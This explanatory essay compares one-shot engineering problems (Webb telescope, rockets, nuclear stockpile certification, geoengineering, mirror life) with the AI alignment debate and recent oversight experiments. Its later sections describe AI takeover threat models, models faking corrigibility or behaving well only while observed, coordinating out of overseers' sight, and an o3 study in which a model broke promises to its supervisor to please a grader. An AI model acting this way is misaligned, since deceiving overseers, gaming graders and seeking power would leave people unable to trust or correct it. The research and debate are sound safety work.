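NASA could not do a trial run of the James Webb Space Telescope in space. The telescope cost about $10 billion, took around twenty years to develop and operates about a million miles from Earth, beyond the reach of astronauts. NASA discovered after the Hubble telescope's launch in 1990 that its mirror was misshapen, but Hubble was in low orbit, so a shuttle crew could fit corrective optics.

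The James Webb Space Telescope had to fold up to fit inside its rocket and then open in space. Kalia, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms*, count 344 single-point failures, or items whose failure alone could have ruined the mission. Many involved the 178 devices that released the folded parts. Engineers usually protect against such failures by duplicating equipment, but they could not duplicate the sunshield, a five-layer sheet the size of a tennis court.

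The supplier of the release devices had estimated their reliability without using test or field data. A new analysis by NASA and its main contractor, Northrop Grumman, put each device's chance of working at 99.94 to 99.96 per cent. If failures are independent, the chance that all 178 work is about 90 per cent at the lower figure (0.9994¹⁷⁸) and about 93 per cent at the higher. Confirming the higher figure by tests alone would take 7,500 releases without a failure, by the rule of three.

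The engineers therefore relied on finding faults before launch, and they found many. Dozens of screws came loose from the sunshield in a vibration test. Someone had cleaned propulsion valves with the wrong solvent, and faulty wiring had sent too much voltage into other parts. These errors cost about $600 million and caused an 18-month delay. In late 2019 a release device failed in a ground test, and the supplier redesigned it. Engineers unfolded the sunshield on Earth for the last time in December 2020, and before launch the teams checked about 600 inspection points.

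The sunshield opened between 28 December 2021 and 4 January 2022. According to NASA (2022), this used 139 of the release devices, about 400 pulleys and 90 cables. Controllers paused for a day to adjust the power system and study the motors that would tighten the layers. The telescope could be deployed only once, but its designers had divided the deployment into more than 50 major steps, by NASA's count, and controllers could stop and think between some of them.

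Kalia and colleagues credit the success to an improved system of inspections. The inspections may well have helped, but one success is weak evidence of that because, by the team's own cautious figures, the release devices had roughly a nine in ten chance of working. The errors found on the ground are better evidence, because at least some of them could have ended the mission.

### Rockets that companies can afford to lose

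A company that builds many copies of a rocket, and flies them without a crew, can choose to learn from crashes. SpaceX lost the first three of its small Falcon 1 rockets, in 2006, 2007 and 2008, to three different faults. On the third flight, the first stage's new engine kept pushing slightly after it shut down, and the first stage ran into the second just after they separated. The leftover thrust had barely registered in ground tests because the pressure in the engine after shutdown was lower than that of the surrounding air. In space, with no air outside, the thrust was enough to cause the collision. SpaceX lengthened the delay before separation, changed almost nothing else, and reached orbit eight weeks later.

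Although the flight was a useful trial for the design, it was close to a critical try for SpaceX. Elon Musk, the company's founder, has said that it had almost no money left and that a fourth failure would have put it out of business. Yudkowsky's shoe company is in the same position.

SpaceX has tested its much larger Starship in a similar way. The first full flight, in April 2023, ended after about four minutes and wrecked part of the launch pad. By October 2025 Starship had flown eleven times. Several of those flights ended in the loss of the upper stage, but SpaceX had also caught returning boosters and brought upper stages down to controlled splashdowns. Two of the losses in early 2025 exposed people outside the company to part of the risk, scattering debris near Caribbean islands and forcing airlines to divert flights.

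Whether a launch is a critical try therefore depends on whose losses we consider, because an astronaut on an untested rocket has more at stake than the agency.

### Certifying nuclear weapons without exploding them

The United States had never tested a full explosion of the bomb design it used on Hiroshima in August 1945, partly because there was enough enriched uranium for only one bomb. Physicists trusted the design because it was simple, firing one piece of uranium into another, and because they had measured the material's behaviour in the laboratory. They did test the more complicated plutonium design before using it.

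The United States carried out its last nuclear explosive test on 23 September 1992, after more than a thousand others. Since the mid-1990s, the directors of its three weapons laboratories have had to assess every year whether the stockpile still works. The programme that supports them, stockpile stewardship, replaces the full test with several partial ones:

- Technicians take some weapons apart every year and look for ageing and defects.
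- In hydrodynamic tests, experimenters replace the plutonium with another heavy metal, set off the explosive around it and take X-ray images as the metal collapses.
- Subcritical experiments in Nevada use real plutonium but keep the multiplication factor *k* below 1, so no self-sustaining chain reaction can start.
- Lasers at Livermore compress small capsules of fusion fuel to study matter under some of the conditions inside a weapon.

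Physicists combine the results in computer simulations, which they check against data from the old explosive tests. To judge whether a weapon's margin, *M*, is large enough, the laboratories compare it with the uncertainty, *U*. Bruce Goodwin of Livermore and Raymond Juzaitis of Los Alamos proposed a common version of this method in 2003.

Modern nuclear weapons have two stages. The first, called the primary, is a fission explosion that has to release enough energy to set off the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary should yield 10 units of energy and the second stage needs 7.

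1. The margin *M* is 10 − 7, or 3.
2. The yield is uncertain by 1 unit and the requirement by 0.75. If these errors are independent, *U* is √(1² + 0.75²), or 1.25.
3. *M*/*U* is 3/1.25, or 2.4. A more cautious reviewer might simply add the two errors, which makes *U* 1.75 and the ratio 1.7.

Both ratios are well above 1. But suppose a form of ageing that nobody has thought to look for has lowered the true yield by 2.5 units. The real margin is then 0.5, well below *U*, but the calculated ratio is still 2.4. Critics of the method object that *U* includes only uncertainties that somebody has identified. Like the safety factor for igniting the atmosphere, the ratio is not a probability.

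The laboratories' main protection against unknown effects is to keep the weapons close to designs tested before 1992. They replace ageing parts with near copies and avoid changes to the nuclear components where they can. The W52 missile warhead shows why. During an earlier pause in testing, from 1958 to 1961, designers replaced its explosive with a safer one and expected it to work. When they tested the changed warhead in 1963, it produced only a small fraction of its intended yield. Later teams have better computers and far more test data, but small departures from the tested designs can add up over decades of replacements.

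In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons testing to resume. A few days later his energy secretary said the planned tests would check parts of the weapons without setting off a nuclear explosion. The case for doing without explosive tests is strong while the United States relies on weapons that differ little from designs it has already tested. It would be much weaker for a new design, as Castle Bravo showed.

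### When the full test is the deployment

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the best-studied method, aircraft would release sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form a haze of tiny droplets. Alan Robock, Martin Bunzl, Ben Kravitz and Georgiy Stenchikov argued in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010) that nobody could test this method in the atmosphere without fully carrying it out.

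A small release of sulfur can show how droplets first form. In a lasting programme, however, new sulfur would enter air that already contained droplets, and some of it would make those droplets larger. Larger droplets reflect less light for their weight and fall out of the air sooner, so their growth determines how much sulfur a programme needs for a given amount of cooling. Researchers could observe this growth only in a cloud that would spread around the world.

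The other difficulty is natural variation in climate. Suppose the average global temperature varies randomly by about 0.1°C from year to year, and researchers compare *n* years of spraying with *n* years without. The uncertainty in the difference is about 0.1 × √(2/*n*)°C, and they want the cooling to be twice that.

| Cooling produced by the test | Years needed with spraying, and again without |
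|---|---|
| 0.2°C | 2 |
| 0.1°C | 8 |
| 0.05°C | 32 |

As with Weinberg's mice, halving the effect quadruples the size of the experiment needed. The table is optimistic because it leaves out the warming trend and covers only the global average. Regional rainfall, which matters more for harvests, varies much more from year to year. Robock and his colleagues warned that a test large enough to measure such effects could disrupt food production for very many people.

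Douglas MacMynowski, David Keith, Ken Caldeira and Ho-Jeong Shin replied in *Can We Test Geoengineering?* (2011) that a smaller test would have to run longer. They argued that a test below full strength could reveal some of the climate's large-scale responses if the dose rose and fell in a regular pattern. They accepted that a short test would miss slow changes and that regional effects would be harder to detect. Volcanoes also provide evidence. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or so. But an eruption is a single pulse, so it reveals little about the effects of droplets replenished for decades.

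Unlike a bomb, geoengineering could also begin with a small dose and increase slowly. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so an early mistake would probably be reversible. Stopping becomes more dangerous later, because if the haze had been offsetting a lot of warming, most of it would return within a decade or two. A gradual start gives people time to correct the problems they notice, but they might not be able to tell whether a drought in the third year was natural.

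Even small experiments have been hard to carry out. Harvard researchers planned to release up to about two kilograms of material from a balloon, but in 2021 they called off a test of the equipment in Sweden after opposition from groups including the Saami, the region's indigenous people. Harvard ended the project in 2024. In 2025 a British government agency, ARIA, announced about £57 million for research that includes small outdoor trials, and Florida banned geoengineering. Later that year a private company, Stardust Solutions, raised $60 million and said it hoped to begin outdoor experiments in 2026. All these trials are far too small to show how geoengineering would change the climate, which is the most important question, so the objection from 2010 still applies to it.

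Mirror bacteria could not be withdrawn in the same way. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use almost only left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but chemists have built some mirror-image proteins and enzymes, which could be useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

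In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells themselves, published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*. Mirror molecules are useful because they break down slowly, but the scientists argued that this same property could make a mirror organism deadly. Immune systems recognise many bacteria by the shapes of their molecules, and often have to cut up their proteins to mount a full response. Both steps might fail against mirror bacteria. The viruses and many of the microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack mirror ones, which could then spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists thought making a mirror organism was at least a decade away, and urged that nobody try unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe.

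Such evidence is difficult to get. Researchers can expose immune cells to mirror proteins, which cannot reproduce, and measure the response. They can also grow ordinary bacteria on nutrients that have no handedness, to see whether a mirror cell might find enough food. But the only full test of whether a mirror bacterium would spread in the wild is to release one, and nobody could recall it. Even keeping one safely in a laboratory would require that no one ever make a serious mistake. Biologists who tested the dangers of genetic engineering in the 1970s could use weakened bacteria that still had natural enemies, whereas a mirror bacterium might have very few.

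Some scientists think the danger may be smaller than this suggests, because most food in nature has the wrong handedness for a mirror cell and the cell might grow too slowly to compete. They may be right, but underestimating the danger would be far worse than overestimating it, and the known benefits of mirror molecules do not require a living mirror cell. Since 2024 much of the argument has been about where research should stop. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China works on mirror-image molecules, has argued for keeping research on the molecules separate from any attempt to make an organism. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* listed mirror life among the threats behind its latest Doomsday Clock setting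 and noted that countries still had no agreed plan to deal with it.

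## The dispute over AI alignment: how much can be learned beforehand

Biologists can avoid the danger of mirror bacteria by never making them, but AI developers are already building a series of increasingly capable systems. Researchers experiment on these systems as they appear. The dispute is over how much they can learn from those experiments about a later system that could overpower humanity.

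### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence, which they define as a machine better than every human at almost every mental task. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the website Lawfare, explains why they expect such a machine's aims to differ from those its makers intended. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, rather than writing its aims themselves, and they cannot tell from the numbers what it will do in a new situation. The book compares this process to evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children but left them with a craving for ice cream.

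While a system is weak, its makers can correct such a mistake by retraining it or switching it off. A superintelligence might prevent both. It would also have options that no system had during testing, just as Soares's mock dictator gains new options once he rules the whole country.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky points out that lending someone ten dollars cannot show whether they are fit to look after a billion. If half the candidates are thieves, and a thief steals the ten dollars 5 per cent of the time, a candidate who returns the money is 51 per cent likely to be honest, up from 50. If the thieves are patient enough never to steal a small sum, the probability stays at 50 per cent however often the test is repeated.

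Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists more differences in a comment under the essay. Developers often put several changes into a new model after only basic tests of each. A capable system may also distinguish a test from real responsibility for a company's research, whereas a rocket cannot detect whether it is carrying astronauts. Even a system whose goals were good during testing might change them later, when many copies of it are making discoveries and discussing strategy with one another.

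### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, answered Yudkowsky in 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He complained that Yudkowsky often switched between claiming that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try and claiming that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Christiano rejected the second claim and expected trial and error to teach researchers a lot about which methods work.

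A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that earlier systems might help whether a kind of misalignment appears early or late. If it appears early, researchers can study it in systems too weak to do great harm, and if it appears late, the earlier systems are free of it and can do much useful work, including alignment research. Yudkowsky's 2022 argument raises a difficulty in both cases. If deception appears about as early as the typical alignment problem, about half of these problems will first appear in systems that can already deceive the people studying them.

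In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from earlier systems but denies that they will learn enough. Engineers had learned from earlier probes and still lost Mars Observer. In the essay's comments, he clarifies that "one shot" means only that a failure would rule out another attempt, not that the situation is entirely new. On that definition, he and Christiano can both accept that there will be a critical try, but they disagree about how well lessons from weaker systems transfer to stronger ones.

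Yudkowsky thinks lessons from AI systems that cannot kill everyone will transfer poorly to systems that can, for two reasons. He thinks the change between these systems is far larger than the change from a NASA test chamber to space. He also thinks developers understand what happens inside an AI system much less well than NASA's physicists understood space. The second reason is easier to check, since researchers can measure how well they predict the behaviour of present systems.

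### What the Maginot Line can show

The Maginot Line is Yudkowsky's main example of learning that was real but insufficient. He imagines a French official in 1929 who denies that France has only one try, using arguments like those of AI optimists.

| The official's argument | What it seems to stand for |
|---|---|
| Soldiers will fight many separate battles | Developers will get many tries with individual systems |
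| The German army will cross the border one battalion at a time | AI will improve gradually |
| Russia might attack Germany | Other AI systems will restrain a dangerous one |
| France could raise a German child to reveal how Germany will fight, while it is still too young to lie | Developers can use early AI systems to control later ones |

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that such plans are worthless. He argues that all the plans France tried made up a single attempt, and that ideas that work in easy conditions often "fail under load".

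Commenters object that the analogy does not settle how much of what people learn from weaker AI systems will apply to stronger ones. Sam Marks, who had earlier criticized Yudkowsky, describes the problem as a series of capability levels. In his account, each level carries some chance of an irreversible catastrophe, and work on weaker systems can lower that chance. The series ends either in such a catastrophe or in AI systems that can handle the problem from then on.

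As an invented example, suppose there are five such levels, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe at each. Humanity then has a 33 per cent chance of getting through all five (0.8⁵). If earlier work reduces the risk at each level to 4 per cent, that chance rises to 82 per cent (0.96⁵). Both cases involve critical tries, so the existence of such tries is not evidence for the higher risk over the lower one.

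Another commenter notes that Germany's plan was also a single attempt, and that it succeeded. One side usually wins a war, so having only one try cannot make failure likely for both. A single contest also helps the weaker side, since a player who wins 60 per cent of games will win a best-of-five match 68 per cent of the time. The commenter mostly agrees with Yudkowsky about AI, but for a different reason. They argue that a single attempt is dangerous when the tests differ greatly from the real thing and the problem is hard in itself. An army can make mistakes and still win if its enemy makes more, whereas a single mistake can destroy a space probe.

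The same commenter doubts that gradual progress is reassuring by itself. People who feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere would have learned little by testing one with a tenth of its power, then a fifth, and so on. Smaller steps help only if there is reason to think each one reveals or reduces the danger of the next.

A third objection in the comments is that every extinction is final, so calling a threat "one-shot" adds nothing to calling it a threat of extinction. The commenter asks about an asteroid on course for Earth. One answer is that if a first mission fails to deflect the asteroid, people can send another while time remains, whereas launching a hostile superintelligence would itself destroy the chance of a second attempt.

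Kokotajlo is one of the few people in the exchange to offer numbers. He would give humanity about a two in three chance of success if there were one critical try and the people involved were as optimistic about their own project as people usually are. He expects several such tries, as each generation of AI systems builds the next. At those odds, the chance of succeeding at two independent tries would be 44 per cent. After allowing for secrecy, poor understanding and competition between companies, he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 per cent if the companies carry on as planned. His overall estimate of disaster is lower because governments might agree on rules first. These figures are rough judgements, and he is pessimistic mostly because of how he expects companies to behave.

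### Four ways AI systems could gain the upper hand

Whether there will be a critical try also depends on how power is divided. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* ties the idea to a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans, and distinguishes four kinds. Carlsmith chose the point at which AI systems gain such an advantage because human survival would from then on depend on what they decide to do. Until then, people can rely on the systems being unable to win.

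| Kind of advantage | How humans could lose control |
|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from any other |
| Coordinated | Several agents could take over by working together, and are able to arrange this |
| Correlated, short period | Several agents seek power at about the same time without any arrangement |
| Correlated, long period | Several agents seek power over a longer time, again without any arrangement |

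Distributing power works best against unilateral takeovers. No person today could take over the world without other people's cooperation, and Carlsmith thinks we should try to keep every AI system in the same position. The rest of the world would need strong and constantly improving defences, which becomes difficult if one system starts far ahead or improves itself very quickly. Dividing the work among a million copies of one model does not help either, because Carlsmith counts copies that pursue the same outcome as a single agent.

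However, this defence may depend on other AI agents. People may need one superintelligent system to stop another from hacking their computers, and a third to supervise an assistant whose work they cannot follow. Spreading power among AI systems could then prevent any single agent from winning, but the agents might still win by coordinating.

Preventing the coordinated kind of advantage requires keeping power with something other than AI agents. Carlsmith mentions software that does not pursue goals of its own, tools whose properties humans can verify, and technologies that make defence easier than attack. Another option is to deny agents private channels for planning together. He thinks this could work for systems slightly more capable than people but would be hard with much more capable ones. If development continues, he expects some group of agents to gain this kind of advantage eventually.

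Yudkowsky thinks setting AI systems against each other is hopeless if nobody knows how to align any of them. He expects superintelligent systems to negotiate an arrangement that suits them all, and sees no reason why it would spare humans. He and Carlsmith therefore disagree about whether people can prevent such a deal, or at least delay it long enough to matter.

An advantage that depends on agents' actions being correlated over a short period is even harder to prevent, because agents that can't communicate can still respond to the same event. Suppose each of ten agents has a 1 per cent chance of seeking power in a given week. If their choices are independent, the chance that all ten do so in the same week is 1 in 10²⁰. If all ten would instead seek power in response to the same event, such as a war, and that event has a 1 per cent chance of occurring that week, the chance is 1 per cent.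 One agent's attempt to seek power could also be the event that triggers the rest, since they might join in to share the gains.

Correlated failures by AI agents are easier to avoid when they are spread over a long period, because people have time to recover between them. If one agent escapes from a laboratory and a second escapes in another country six months later, people may have dealt with the first by then. If they cannot recover that quickly, failures spread over a long period are the most worrying kind, because even a loose connection between the agents' choices could be enough to cause them.

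A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks all four kinds may come too late. People could start a process that steadily reduces their control, such as automating research, and not stop it because they don't want to. The important decision would then have been made before any AI system had a decisive advantage.

### Can each generation align the next?

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a 2025 reply to the book, argues that no one needs to make one large leap. Developers would train agents about as capable as skilled people, those agents would build slightly more capable successors that they could trust, and the successors would do the same. No overseer would ever have to judge a system vastly more intelligent than itself, and the amount of oversight work would grow as the systems became more capable.

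In the more cautious version of this plan, nobody has to trust the first agents with unlimited power.

1. Developers train an agent to follow instructions on research projects that would take an expert a year, and check the results.
2. They ask it to build a system that can be trusted with two-year projects.
3. Several one-year agents share the job of grading that system's work. They can also set it questions to which only they have the answer, such as forecasts of events that have already happened.
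4. The new system builds the next, and the range of tasks on which the systems follow instructions widens each time.

The reply also draws the opposite lesson from the book's comparison with evolution. Contraception let people have sex without having children, but most people still want children, often their own. An aim that arose under old conditions has largely survived a drastic change in people's options. The reply presents its two stories as plausible and concludes that the book's arguments are compatible with a chance of AI takeover anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent.

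Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this strategy in the book and argue that an AI system able to solve the alignment problem would be too intelligent and too dangerous to trust. In online material that Kraus quotes, they add that humans "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. They therefore disagree with the 2025 reply about whether the first agent in the chain can be capable enough to do useful alignment research while people can still check its work.

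A commenter on the 2025 reply gives a reason to doubt that they can. In an early experiment, people rewarded a simulated hand for grasping a ball. The hand learned to create the illusion of holding it, because that was easier and the people could not tell the difference. The commenter asks readers to imagine the same thing happening with arguments for the safety of an alignment plan. The commenter also disputes that an uncertain question should get middling odds. Someone asked for the last digit of 139! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 139) might call every digit equally likely, until they notice that one of the numbers is 10, so the answer must be 0. The point about probability is fair, but applying it to AI requires an equally decisive argument about AI.

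*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* compares the strategy to a space agency that builds its rockets from wood because nobody has invented metalworking. The agency has no idea what material would survive burning fuel, but reports good progress because it has moved from maple to oak. The comparison assumes a barrier between the methods developers have and the ones they need, like the one between wood and metal, but people who favour the strategy expect no such barrier.

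Kraus raises the same question in his review of the book. Yudkowsky and Soares write that systems people can safely test operate "under a different regime" from those that could kill everyone, but he sees no clear reason to expect a sharp difference between the two. He suggests that they may be assuming a threshold in intelligence like the one between chimpanzees and humans. Without such a threshold, improving safety one generation at a time might keep working. He adds that historical analogies can support either side. Nuclear weapons developed from explosives that were already lethal, while the predecessors of any superintelligence have so far been mainly fairly harmless chatbots.

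Even without a clean break, the step-by-step approach could still fail, because small errors can add up. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of passing on its makers' intentions, and nobody corrects a failure, the chance that those intentions survive 30 generations is 74 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, it is 97 per cent. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay similarly argues that if AI systems keep improving long after humans have stopped taking part, every generation of successors would have to be as well disposed as the last.

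*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even a moderately difficult problem is dangerous under these conditions. Its example is a builder who has never heard of brakes or steering and has to produce a safe vehicle on the first try. In its scenario, a developer aligns a system not quite powerful enough to kill everyone, and learns to detect and fix the ways it was faking. The developer still gets no retry when moving to a more powerful system.

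### What good behaviour in tests reveals

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* takes a position between these two sides. It describes a hypothetical AI system called Yunna, which is equal to about a thousand very capable people and is mostly corrigible (a corrigible system accepts correction and does not resist being shut down). According to the essay, very careful people who tried to make Yunna fully corrigible by improving it step by step would probably, but not certainly, fail.

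The essay roughly estimates a 25 per cent chance that a sudden jump in Yunna's abilities causes disaster, a 50 per cent chance that deception does, and a 70 per cent chance that confusion about what corrigibility means does. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. The essay calls this thinking out loud, and the figures suggest where extra effort would matter most. Halving the risk from confusion would more than double the chance of success, to about 24 per cent.

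Wentworth, whose list of ways that trial and error can fail prompted the essay, thinks the plan is certain to fail. He argues that training rewards a system for output that looks corrigible and puts no direct pressure on how it thinks. A system could therefore learn to give a convincing account of searching its own mind for bad intentions without doing so. The essay's author answers that a student who passes harder and harder algebra tests, with the teacher out of the room and no hidden devices, probably understands algebra. Wentworth replies that people who measure an easy substitute for the thing they care about usually misunderstand how the two are related, and may not even learn in which direction to change their minds.

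Both accept that Yunna would pass many tests, but they disagree about whether passing is evidence about her motives. The student's example is more convincing about ability than about motive, because a student who can't do algebra can't pass an algebra test just by choosing to, but a system that isn't corrigible might be able to pass by behaving well while it is being observed.

### Making trial and error possible

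One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay would drop the phrase "one shot" and use control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping systems on course. Control fails when a system drifts faster than its operators can correct it. The commenter sees this pattern in the losses of Viking 1 and Mars Observer and in the fall of France. An AI system might also hide its drift or interfere with the correction. The commenter names Beren Millidge as more optimistic about alignment as a control problem.

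The optimistic case is that people can influence both speeds. Wentworth had concentrated on worlds where trial and error fails, because he thought humanity would probably succeed in the others. But how likely each kind of world is depends partly on what people do now. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that trial and error will be possible, and that humanity succeeds 80 per cent of the time if it is and 5 per cent of the time if it isn't. The overall chance of success is then 42.5 per cent. Doubling the chance of success in the harder case would raise the overall chance to 45 per cent, while raising the chance that trial and error is possible from 50 to 60 per cent would raise it to 50 per cent.

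These numbers are invented, and they favour the second approach only if people can change the conditions. Researchers could build better isolated environments for testing, keep dangerous material out of training data, and learn to read models' internal states. They could also guard against fixes that pass safety tests by luck. If developers try 20 useless fixes, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Statisticians correct for this by demanding stronger evidence as the number of attempts grows. Developers could do the same, and keep some tests that they never use to guide training. None of this would help much if a system's abilities jumped suddenly, so the disagreement with Wentworth's approach is about whether the conditions for trial and error are fixed.

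A more sceptical argument is that every technical plan ends by applying lessons to a system on which they have not been tested. Experimenters work on systems weaker than the one they fear, and theorists formed their ideas by observing a world without superintelligence. On this view, a plan can reduce the risk by making the lessons more likely to carry over or by narrowing the gap between the systems studied and the one eventually built, but the only way to avoid the risk altogether is not to build the system.

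Kokotajlo describes two ways to make the step smaller. Developers can make a critical try less of a first try by running tests that closely resemble the real situation and that the system cannot recognise as tests. They can also make it less critical by adding monitoring, backup defences and rewards for AI systems that cooperate, so that a mistake does less harm. Another commenter hopes that tools for reading models' internal states will turn some critical failures into ordinary ones by catching them early. Someone replied that a company that caught such a failure would keep building, because otherwise a rival would overtake it.

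### Deploying, pacing and stopping

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a series of systems, watches how people use and misuse them, and applies what it learns to the next one. OpenAI believes that both the company and society adapt better to several moderate changes than to one very large one. This trial and error depends on each release resembling the next and on dangerous flaws showing up while people can survive them.

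Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that this loop is now running too fast. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of AI systems so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation in November. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so the odds of harm are not fixed.

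Carlsmith's volcano example suggests a limit to this view, since an action can turn out safe no matter how people carry it out. For instance, training might never produce systems that pretend to be aligned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Amodei proposes five principles for the law, covering risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and the pacing of new systems. The speed limit is the most relevant to critical tries. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.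 Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reports the training delay.

Over six generations, 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, and the legal waits would add about 12 to 18 months. A wait is useful only if people spend it on tests whose results apply to the next model and are willing to act on bad results. Kokotajlo reports that in several war games run by his group, the AI systems told company chiefs that they could not reliably align the next generation and needed more time. The chiefs overruled them because competitors were close behind. These games illustrate why Amodei wants the rule to bind every leading company, though they are not evidence of what real executives would do.

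Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty requiring governments to monitor most of the world's advanced AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. They argue that a halt by one company or country would only delay the danger, since others would continue. In his essay, Yudkowsky argues that good engineers succeed at unforgiving projects mainly by refusing the ones they do not know how to do. For example, an aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that makes people immortal would decline, however careful NASA's methods are, because nobody has a good enough theory of what such a virus would look like. He thinks people understand ageing much better than they understand what goes on inside AI systems.

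Each pair of strategies divides on a different premise:

| Strategies | What their supporters disagree about |
|---|---|
| Iterative deployment and pacing | Whether safety work can keep up at the speed that competition sets |
| Pacing and stopping | Whether a few extra months per generation would teach developers enough before a critical try |
| Iterative deployment and stopping | Whether dangerous flaws will appear in systems whose failures people can survive |

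The strategies overlap in practice. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI also wants to pace development, and a government could begin with mandatory waits and then halt development if the tests went badly. That plan requires someone to recognise the last safe moment to stop. Carlsmith doubts that anyone would necessarily know when it came, because each new AI system might be slightly more likely than the last to succeed if it tried to take over.

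## Experiments and incidents with AI systems

Putting an AI system in a position to take over and seeing what it does would settle this dispute, but nobody can do that safely. Researchers can measure parts of the problem, such as whether a weak system can supervise a stronger one and whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Since the summer of 2026 they have also had a record of real failures, in which AI agents under test broke into outside computers or misused real websites.

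### Supervising a more capable system

People supervising a superintelligent system would have to judge work they could not do themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of this problem with existing models, using a small model in place of the human supervisor.

1. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, which it did with many mistakes.
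2. They trained a much larger model on those flawed labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find the best it could do.
4. They calculated how much of the gap between the small model's score and that best score the larger model had closed in step 2.

If the small model scores 60 per cent, the best score is 90 and the larger model reaches 75 after training on flawed labels, the larger model has closed half the gap. The larger models usually did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues adjusted the training so that the larger model could keep answers it was confident about. GPT-4 then performed almost as well as GPT-3.5, the previous generation, although its supervisor was only about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. The method worked much worse for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, where it usually closed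 about a tenth of the gap. Developers use such predictions to train models to behave well, so this is the task that matters most for alignment.

Peter Hase and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that models trained on correct answers to easy questions often answered hard questions about as well as models trained on hard ones. This is encouraging for a supervisor who can judge simple work reliably.

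In both experiments the stronger model had no reason to mislead anyone. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that work against their overseers. They had models of different abilities play games in which one side tries to catch or restrain the other, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9 per cent. They then estimated how well oversight would work if each system, once checked, helped to check a stronger one. When the final system was 400 points ahead in general ability, the estimated success rate was 52 per cent in a debating game, 13.5 per cent in Mafia (a game about identifying secret killers), 10 per cent when the task was to find flaws planted in code, and 9.4 per cent in a war game.

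These results count against a plan in which each generation of AI systems polices a hostile successor. They are weaker evidence about a plan in which each generation trains a successor that is trustworthy from the start, because the stronger player in these games was always trying to win.

### How training changes what a model pursues

In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A model can learn to pursue what the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. As long as both lead to the same behavior, nobody can tell which one the model is pursuing by watching it.

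*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained each version further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave the model a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

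| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents about the grader raised the rate at which the early version broke the promise by 16 percentage points, and the late version's rate by 78. They roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. A developer who had tested only the early version would have badly underestimated how much the late version's honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

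The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided increasingly with the grader against users and leaders, although the strength of the trend varied between tasks. When the documents set users against leaders without the grader, the results changed little during training. To check the method, the team trained other models to please a particular party, and the method identified the right party each time.

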